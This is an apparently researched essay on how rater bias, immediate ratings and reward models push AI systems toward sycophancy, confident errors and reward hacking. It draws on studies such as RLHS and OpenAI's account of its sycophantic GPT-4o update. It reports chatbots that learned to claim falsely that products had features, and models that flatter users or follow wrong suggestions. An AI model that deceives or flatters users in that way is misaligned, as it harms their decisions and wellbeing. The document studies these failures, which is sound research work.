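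How fatigue would affect comparisons is unclear. If answer positions are random, a tired rater who keeps clicking the left-hand answer adds noise but no preference for confident wording. A tired rater who stops checking claims and judges by style would do more harm, because that would lower d in the calculation above. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to give the same raters pairs with known errors at the beginning and end of a shift.

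### Is time the real constraint?

Five more minutes would probably help a rater comparing the two answers about refreezing chicken if the rater could open a food-safety page. Without one, the rater can only reread two confident-sounding answers. Even with the page, the rater has to care enough to look and understand the difference between chicken thawed in a fridge and chicken thawed on a counter.

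In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separates some of these obstacles. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Each screen showed the figure, its source table and the rules for deciding whether it was valid, so participants could see all the evidence for most of the errors.

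Participants spent about 55 seconds on each figure, nearly as long as the raters in He and colleagues' study spent on a whole pair of answers. They caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors with figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

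At these rates, the earlier calculation implies that a confident answer would win 20% of comparisons if it had a wrong digit and 48% if it had a conceptual error. Preference labels from such raters would strongly discourage visible slips but do almost nothing to discourage conceptual errors. These estimates are probably optimistic, because Beck and colleagues' participants knew that their job was to check a specific figure.

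People who spent longer on the task were not noticeably more accurate, with a correlation below 0.04. Once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds, attitudes and experimental conditions, more time went with higher accuracy, but also with more false alarms. Neither result shows what would happen if raters had more time, because participants set their own pace. People who find a task difficult often take longer, which could hide a benefit of the extra time.

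Beck and colleagues offered a randomly chosen half of the participants a 75p bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. This suggests that many people were already trying and had reached the limit of what they understood. But the bonus was worth only 7.5p on average, on top of a £1.95 fee, so a larger or more certain reward might still work.

Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to do the extra work of typing in the correct value after each rejection. A company that asks raters to justify every complaint about an answer might therefore receive fewer complaints, including fewer valid ones. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the errors.

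Hidden test questions are a common way to encourage raters to be careful. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) found that people who answered all of these questions correctly also did better on other comparisons. This shows that test questions can identify good raters, but it doesn't show that they make careless raters more careful. The study also limited the other comparisons to those where a reward model was more than 90% confident in the recorded winner. A rater could do well on such clear cases and still miss a subtle falsehood.

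Hiring self-described experts may not make up for raters' lack of knowledge. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with training in the subject scored 80.8%, even though English was not their first language. The researchers suspect the recruitment platform's description of expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. The students may also have been more motivated, so training might not account for the whole difference.

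Crowdworkers can also struggle with tasks that other people find straightforward. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers labelled texts from published studies and agreed with the studies' original coders less often than language models did. Their agreement with the original coders stayed low even on tasks where those coders agreed more with each other, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. A lack of training or attention probably contributed.

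Experts sometimes apply a standard that untrained raters wouldn't discover by searching, however long they spent. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared judgements of supportive conversations. Crowdworkers thought the supporter had strongly communicated an understanding of the other person's situation in 50% of the conversations, while experts thought so in 20%. In one case, experts gave only weak credit for "Being alone is difficult" because it paraphrased what the person had said. The experts' standard isn't necessarily the one users care about, but a company that wants raters to apply it has to train them in it or hire people who already use it.

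*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models, provides some indirect evidence on access to sources. People checked preference labels with the help of search engines and leading language models. Training on the checked labels raised a reward model's average score on standard tests by 2.3 points, compared with only 0.1 points when language models did the checking without people.

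The larger gain is consistent with the idea that raters need outside evidence, but this comparison can't show how much of it came from searching, the AI's help or the people's own judgement. Raters who search presumably also take longer, so part of the gain may come from the extra time. An experiment that gave all raters ten minutes, but only some of them sources, would help separate the effect of sources from the effect of time.

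## When an answer's value appears only later

When a user wants help writing to a sister after a quarrel, the quality of the draft depends on whether the user sends it, how the sister takes it, and how the two get on afterwards. None of that has happened when the rater records a choice, so the rater can't look it up. By contrast, a rater with an hour and a food-safety page can check whether thawed chicken may go back in the freezer.

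Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ratings given before the outcome is visible can be distorted, because the rater has to predict the outcome and bases that prediction partly on the answer itself. A model can therefore earn a better rating by giving advice that sounds as if it will turn out well, even if it won't.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues start from the user's utility, which is the total benefit the user gets from whatever follows the conversation:

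U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r measures how well things go for the user at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so anyone scoring the answer then has to average over the outcomes that might follow.

The foresight value is what the user would estimate that average to be, given their beliefs after reading the answer. The hindsight value is based on a real or simulated outcome. In the simulated version, a world model (a model that predicts what happens next) predicts the consequences of the user's decision without relying on what the assistant said, and the hindsight value is the average over those predictions.

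Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. Score a purchase as 1 if the television has the feature and −1 if it doesn't, and score leaving without one as 0. If the shop's chatbot says that none of them qualifies, the shopper leaves, and both values are 0. If the chatbot falsely says that television A has 8K, and the shopper buys it feeling 90% sure that this is true, the foresight value is

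0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The hindsight value is −1. The false claim raised the shopper's expectations without changing the television, so a rater will prefer the false answer when the conversation ends, even with more time to reread it, but will prefer the true one after plugging in the television.

Hindsight also has to reach far enough. Liang and colleagues show that if a judge compares two assistants after N steps, the difference in utility can be wrong by at most

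γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards at a single step. Take steps of one week, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, so that the most anyone can gain in total is 10. A judgement after ten weeks could then be wrong by as much as 3.1, and a judgement after 50 weeks by only 0.05. A television shows its resolution on the first evening, but a change of career may take years to judge.

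### Training a shop assistant

In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of each product, including some that the shop has left unspecified. The customer has one essential requirement but can't see the features, and so has to ask. The utility depends on what the customer buys:

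- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- U = −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- U = (lowest price of any suitable product) / (price paid) if the product has it

In one test, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Television B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought B. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

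In this part of the work, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, played the customer, decided what to buy, and judged which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. It based the immediate labels on the conversation alone. Before giving the hindsight labels, it was told whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers then used about 10,000 comparisons of each kind to train smaller Llama models, some with a reward model and some with direct preference optimisation. The results below are for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

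| Training method | Labels | Customer satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A purchase scores below 0 only if the product lacks the required feature, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, an example of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

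Hindsight training on shopping also seems to have made the models somewhat more truthful on other tasks. Llama 3 8B's average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on hindsight labels, but was 0.43 after training on immediate labels.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States to test two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on each kind of label. Each person used one of the chatbots in a single shopping scenario, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

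| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate labels | Chatbot trained on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of the misleading chatbot were only 0.05 higher, far too small a gap in a study of this size to show that people preferred it. If the ratings followed a bell curve with the spread the researchers report, a random user of the misleading chatbot would give a higher immediate rating than a random user of the other chatbot about 51% of the time. With hindsight ratings, the user of the other chatbot would give the higher rating about 71% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these splits become a score advantage of about 0.06 for the misleading chatbot in the immediate ratings and 0.90 for the better one in the hindsight ratings.

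Immediate ratings were sometimes informative, however. Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight labels, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases. The researchers found no significant correlation among users of the other chatbot, although they were the same kind of raters doing the same task. A developer who finds that immediate ratings agree with outcomes before training therefore can't assume that they will still agree afterwards.

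The hindsight ratings could miss bad advice too. People who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone a chatbot had wrongly put off a suitable television never found out. Outside the laboratory, too, people usually see the results of the advice they took but not of the option they turned down. The participants were also spending imaginary money to meet requirements set by the researchers, so "regret" here is milder than the word suggests.

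### How much the simulation leaves out

Because a language model supplied all the training labels, the experiment doesn't directly show that human raters would have taught the chatbot to mislead. To check whether the model's labels resembled human judgments, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios from the training set. The majority preferred the same shop as Llama 3.1 70B in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement on the preferred shop were only 74%, all ten would still match about one time in 20.

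The shopping task is also an easy case for hindsight, because the television's resolution was in the chatbot's table and a rater with that table could have caught the false claim during the conversation. The experiment therefore shows the harm of rating without a relevant fact, which giving raters more time and a product sheet would also have prevented. With the message to the sister, the missing fact doesn't exist yet when the rater judges the answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

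Even in the shop, a limited view of the outcome allowed bad advice. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight labels said that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. The utility was 770 / 950, or 0.81, but the customer learned only that A's racks were adjustable, so had no reason to complain. Labels of this kind penalise false claims about the chosen product much more reliably than silence about a better one.

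Simulated outcomes can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors do less harm than a rater's mistaken predictions, because the assistant can't influence the simulator's errors by wording its answer differently. They tested a less accurate simulator by replacing the 70B model with Llama 2 7B. For assistants trained with a reward model, utility dropped from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate labels.

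But an error that the assistant can't influence may still reward bad advice. Suppose the world model overestimates how often people are happier after resigning. Advice to resign will then earn too much reward, however honestly the assistant words it, and training will produce more of it. In the shop, the simulator only had to report whether a product had a feature. Predicting how a resignation or a family quarrel turns out is much harder, and the errors are less likely to cancel out.

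### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how a company can rely on immediate approval both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday, the company was convinced from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

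In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer account on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One of the changes was the reward signal from users' clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

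An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone changing the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and users' clicks favour the flattering answer by 1. If the clicks have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer earns more reward once

w × 1 > (1 − w) × 0.2

which is true for any w above one sixth. At a weight of 10%, the candid answer still wins, and at 20% it loses. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. It has also not said what the same update would have done without the clicks, so their share of the blame remains uncertain.

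OpenAI's checks before release did not measure sycophancy. Its prepared tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly check for it. Some expert testers worried more about changes in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to its small user trial, which had gone well, and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

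The user trial measured clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Users who enjoyed being flattered would have shifted all three in the update's favour, and similar users' clicks had already influenced the training in the same direction. The trial was therefore a poor check on the reward signal, because both depended on how people felt about an answer soon after reading it.

The episode does not measure regret. OpenAI published no figures on whether people who had liked particular answers later changed their minds, and it withdrew the update because of how the model was behaving, before most consequences of the model's advice could have appeared.

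Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer some updates to volunteers first. In its post from the week of the withdrawal, OpenAI had promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting and using feedback. The list of improvements in the May account doesn't include this, and OpenAI didn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

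### Following users for weeks

"Long-term satisfaction" could mean how people rate an assistant after weeks of use, or how well they are doing by then. Several recent trials measured both, and the two measures often led to different conclusions.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions friendlier and keener to build a relationship, and others colder and more formal. After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead was only 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the formal ones more so. A developer who compared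 them only on the first day would have found a difference almost three times as large as the one that remained after four weeks.

Users of the friendly versions stayed attached even as their enjoyment faded. They felt sadder about conversations ending, an effect that grew over the month, and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet the friendly versions did not detectably improve their emotional or social health. Continued use can therefore be a misleading sign of benefit, since people may want to return to something they enjoy less than they did at first.

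An agreeable assistant kept its appeal longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to spend three weeks discussing personal problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o, or to have no conversations. One version supported the user's views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral. Users of the supportive version rated their conversations as more helpful throughout and felt increasingly understood.

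But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. They didn't spend less time with others, and the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being. The researchers had classed the satisfaction measure as exploratory. They had also chosen topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so ordinary conversations may have an even smaller effect.

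The more important result for anyone collecting preference labels is that people would still have rated the supportive assistant more helpful if the researchers had asked in the third week instead of on the first day. Waiting improves a rating only if the person learns something relevant to the answer in the meantime, as the shoppers did when they found out what they had bought. Someone who slowly becomes less content with their friends has no obvious reason to blame a chatbot.

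It is not clear why enthusiasm faded in one trial and lasted in the other. Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly the AI was, while the three-week trial varied how much it agreed with people, and people may tire of jokes and shows of emotion sooner than of being told they are right. The underlying models and topics also differed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less understood by every version as the weeks passed, whereas people felt more understood by GPT-4o over time.

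For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults to have a single conversation with GPT-4o. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships, while the rest chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Yet the personal-advice group's well-being was no better than the hobby group's.

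This shows that acting on advice and benefiting from it are separate outcomes. A developer who measured only whether people acted on the advice would have judged these conversations a great success. The advice may still have been good, because good career advice may do little for anyone's mood within three weeks.

### Why later regret rarely becomes a label

A few users return and say how things went. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let the AI make a personal decision. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later told Claude they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

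The classifiers found evidence that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The researchers consider this kind of figure a lower bound. Someone may never connect a bad outcome with the advice, and someone who does has little reason to reopen an old conversation and report it.

Approval is much easier to record because the button is right below the answer. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who click may differ from those who don't, and the risky conversations may not have led to harm. But if a user likes a drafted message and later regrets sending it, the training data will probably include only the initial approval.

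Surveys can capture some of what clicks miss, although they lose participants over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. Nearly two thirds of the sample was lost and nobody was assigned to use the service at random, so it is hard to tell whether the characters replaced human company or people with less company kept returning to them.

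### When an early rating is a good guide

Immediate ratings sometimes hold up well, and the wording of the question seems to matter. Kirk and colleagues also asked people how helpful each conversation had been, and the friendly and formal versions scored almost the same throughout the month. First-day ratings of helpfulness therefore led to the same comparison as ratings four weeks later, while first-day ratings of engagement did not. A stable rating can still be wrong, as the supportive version of GPT-4o shows.

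Ratings can also rise with familiarity. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. People rated the AI as more competent as the days passed, whether or not it had personal information about them, but their ratings of its answers' appropriateness hardly changed. The researchers measured regret only about disclosing personal information, so the results can't show whether the advice worked.

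In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report weeks later that they had. Their rating of the advice's value made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for intention. That rating may be more informative than this result suggests, because people tend to plan on following advice they value, so the two answers probably overlap. Still, asking about intention predicted reported behaviour better than asking about value.

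What people like can also be good for them. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students had to use a well-being app called Flourish twice a week but used it on 3.49 days a week on average. Over the trial, they did slightly better on loneliness and sense of belonging than the comparison group. The app was meant to improve well-being, which may be why frequent use and benefit went together here but not with the friendly chatbots.

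An early rating should be most reliable when the rater has already seen the outcome. A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and check the total before rating the answer. That rating includes some hindsight, without extra work for the developer. A hired rater who reads the same formula without opening the spreadsheet has to predict whether it will work.

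## What a reward model learns from biased choices

When a rater picks the neater of two spreadsheet formulas without testing either, the data records the choice but not the reason. A reward model trained on such data is judged only by how well its scores predict which answer won. Any feature that helps predict the choice can therefore raise an answer's score, whether or not raters meant to reward it.

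A reward model can learn to favour length even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose raters always choose the correct answer, and the correct answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs. A network that can measure length but can't tell which answer is correct will predict their choices best by scoring the longer answer 0.41 higher, the difference that matches a 60% win rate. It will then give long wrong answers the same bonus. Researchers call such a feature a spurious correlation, and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives length and style as examples.

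Real preference data have about this much imbalance. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the time across open datasets. If length were all the network could use, it would learn a bonus of 0.24 to 0.53 for the longer answer from those rates. Yet in the same measurements, the trained reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. Even a small bonus can dominate a ranking if the network detects few other differences between the answers, which may explain the strong correlation.

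### How few slanted labels it takes

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer formatted answers. They started with 71,600 pairs labelled by GPT-4 and removed every sample containing bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one won. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs that also differed only in formatting, counting a tie as half a win.

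| Slanted pairs added | Bold answer scored higher | Answer with list scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of the data | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The slanted pairs make up 0.7% of the total, or about 500 pairs at most. A developer who inspected 100 random pairs would have a roughly even chance of seeing no slanted ones.

The design made the bias easy to learn. The remaining data contained no examples of the formatting, so nothing there could contradict the added pairs, and in those pairs only the formatting could explain the label. Ordinary data include formatted answers that raters rejected as well as ones they preferred, so the same number of biased labels would probably have less effect there. The risk is greatest for features that are rare in training data but easy for a policy to produce.

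Public reward models also differ in which formatting they score higher. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ArmoRM scored the bold version higher 98% of the time but had no bias for or against lists. FsfairX scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time and the emoji version higher only 15% of the time.

### From comparisons to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically how a bias toward agreeing with the user passes from the labels to the trained policy. Their analysis starts with a prompt that implies a false belief. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. Some of the policy's possible answers agree with the user, and the others correct the mistake.

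The comparisons that matter are between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues convert P to log-odds, then average over all the pairs, giving more weight to answers that the policy writes more often:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

B is the average log-odds bias. The reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference between two answers is the log-odds of preferring one to the other. If raters' choices fit that model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, B equals the reward gap, so a positive B means that agreeing answers score higher on average.

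The same algebra applies to any feature that some answers have and others lack. In the earlier calculation about missed errors, a confident wrong answer beat a hedged correct one by 54 votes to 46. If every such comparison split this way, B and the reward gap would both be 0.16.

### Why winning most comparisons isn't enough

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative reward gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mildly appealing and beat corrections 60% of the time. The other 10% are so bad, perhaps because they endorse something dangerous, that they win only 1% of the time. Overall, agreement wins

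0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1% = 54.1%

of comparisons. But the average log-odds is

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09

The win rate is almost the same as in the example with a gap of 0.16, but correction now has the higher average score. A few lopsided losses outweigh many narrow wins because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%, but at high win rates the losses have to be extremely one-sided. With two kinds of agreeing answer, as in this example, agreement could win 90% of comparisons and still have a negative gap only if the worse kind lost by odds of more than a billion billion to one. The exception matters mainly when agreement wins narrowly. The human data on unwarranted agreement are in that range, since raters chose the wrongly agreeing answer 50% to 58% of the time.

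Careless raters can even change the sign. Suppose the raters in this example are only half attentive, in the sense of Cai and Li's formula, so that every split moves halfway towards 50:50. The 60% becomes 55% and the 1% becomes 25.5%. B is now

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−1.07) = +0.07

These raters like agreement no more than before, but their carelessness makes the worst answers look better than they are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging over many labels removes independent noise centred on the raters' true preference. But carelessness pulls every split towards 50%, so more labels from the same raters would leave B at +0.07.

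A developer therefore can't infer the reward gap from win counts alone. Estimating B directly requires several votes on the same pairs, and most preference datasets have too few.

Raters' choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model, for example if their preferences run in a circle. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where B is 0.32 but the best-fitting scores have a gap of −0.07. They also show how much misfit a positive B can tolerate. If every true and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average, then

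reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.16 guarantees a positive gap as long as the average error is below about 1.4 percentage points, which is hard for a real reward model to achieve. With a larger error, the gap may still be positive, but this is no longer guaranteed.

### How training enlarges the gap's effect

The effect of a reward gap on the finished policy depends on β, which sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original policy. The training objective subtracts 1/β from the average reward for each unit of KL divergence from the original policy. At β = 10, a change that adds one unit of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

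Suppose 30% of the policy's initial answers are wrong and confident, and all of them score 0.16 higher than the other 70%. The ideal solution weights each answer by exp(βr), so at β = 5 their weight grows by a factor of exp(5 × 0.16), or 2.23, relative to the rest. Their new share is

(0.3 × 2.23) / (0.3 × 2.23 + 0.7) = 49%

| β | Growth in relative weight | Share of answers that are wrong and confident |
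|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.23 | 49% |
| 10 | 4.95 | 68% |
| 20 | 24.5 | 91% |

The raters and their 54:46 split are the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from how hard the developer optimises.

Values like these occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues set the KL divergence penalty to 0.1 (β = 10) when they trained policies with direct preference optimisation, and started it at 0.01 (β = 100) for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The table can't be used to predict what happened to their policies, because training usually stops well short of the ideal solution and their scores had a different scale. But as expected, policies trained against the slanted reward models used more bold text and lists, and the increase was larger with methods that kept scoring newly written answers during training.

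In reality, scores also vary within each group. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for that case. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. For a given prompt, the change in the share of agreeing answers is

Cov(A, exp(βr)) / average of exp(βr)

with both parts calculated over the original policy's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones, and training then increases agreement. If it is negative, training reduces agreement.

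For small β, the formula simplifies to approximately

β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

where p is the original share of agreeing answers. Using the same numbers as in the table, β = 1 gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.16, a rise of 3.4 percentage points. The exact figure is 3.5.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training adds few percentage points to the rate of a mistake that the model almost never makes at the start. If only 1% of the initial answers were wrong and confident, β = 10 would raise that to 4.8%, which is still nearly five times as many such answers.

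When β is large, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and one in ten scores 2, the average gap is 0.8 in favour of agreement, so light training increases agreement. Above β = 2.2, though, the high-scoring corrections gain enough weight to push agreement below its original level. Conversely, if a few agreeing answers score unusually high, strong training could make the model sycophantic even when the average gap favours correction.

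Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N answers, so only their ranking matters, not the size of the gap between scores. If 30% of answers are again wrong and confident, and all of these score slightly above the rest, a wrong answer wins whenever the N draws include at least one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.7^N, or 51% for two draws and 76% for four. A score advantage of 0.001 would give the same result as one of 0.16. When scores vary within each group, a small gap matters less, because many correct answers will outrank many wrong ones.

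### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used prompts about trivia and common misconceptions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

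The agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model, and it was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The correcting answers scored higher on the remaining prompts, so the results don't show a general preference for agreement, but training would still push the policy towards the user's mistake on about a third of such prompts.

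The gap may partly reflect tone. To get the agreeing answers, the researchers told the model to support the user's stance and not to acknowledge that the stance could be wrong. The instruction for corrections emphasised accuracy and careful checking. The agreeing answers may therefore have sounded more encouraging or more certain, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for these differences or for length. Also, not every prompt contained a clear factual error; one asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

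They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicted the effect of selection, by sorting the prompts by sign and applying best-of-N to a different language model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap had favoured agreement and fell on those where it had favoured correction. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and choose the answers, so this result was partly expected. It is still informative because a gap measured on one model's answers also predicted the direction for another model's.

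A PPO-trained version of that second model was also more sycophantic than the original. This is less direct evidence for the theory, since the PPO version had presumably learned from a different reward model.

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern in them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data, and policies find high-scoring answers that nobody anticipated. Shapira and colleagues say these complications could change the predicted effects. They also measured only small, public reward models, while companies often use larger private ones.

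They also conjecture about where the bias in the labels comes from. A rater may choose an agreeing answer because it seems kind to the user, or because the rater holds the same mistaken belief. If the second reason is important, people who judge answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic reward models than people who judge answers to someone else's. The strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's voters, who write their own prompts, fits this conjecture, but none of these studies tested it by having prompt writers and other raters judge the same answers.

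### Newer reward models and the user's suggestion

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided the problem of tone by changing the user's message and keeping the answer options the same. They took questions from four benchmarks and kept those where a reward model scored the correct option highest. Then they added a suggestion from the user and scored the options again. They tested five reward models, including the one then leading the *RewardBench 2* ranking.

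| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The four newer models followed correct suggestions much more often than wrong ones. The DeBERTa-based model followed about 60% of suggestions, whether right or wrong. Even the best of the five scored a wrong option highest on about a quarter of the questions it otherwise answered correctly.

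Labels don't seem to be the only source of bias. The three Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models, and their rates for wrong suggestions ranged from 24% to 43%. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) makes a related claim about open reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Size may also matter, because the Skywork model with the highest rate was by far the smallest.

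### Stated confidence

Reward models also tend to give higher scores to answers that express confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on pairs of good and bad answers from RewardBench, a dataset for testing reward models. They made two copies of each answer, then added a line at the end stating a confidence of 7 to 10 in one copy and 0 to 3 in the other. An instruction explained the scale.

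A well-calibrated reward model would score a good answer higher with an added line expressing high confidence than with one expressing low confidence, and do the reverse for a bad answer. The reward models the researchers tested consistently scored the confident copy higher in both cases. When the researchers attached low confidence to the good answer and high confidence to the bad one, the models scored the bad answer higher much more often than they had without the added lines.

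Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely include stated confidence levels, so the reward models probably didn't learn these scores from raters' judgements of similar lines. They may instead have generalised from raters' tendency to mark down hedged answers, from the association between confidence and competence in the text that the underlying models learned from, or from both.

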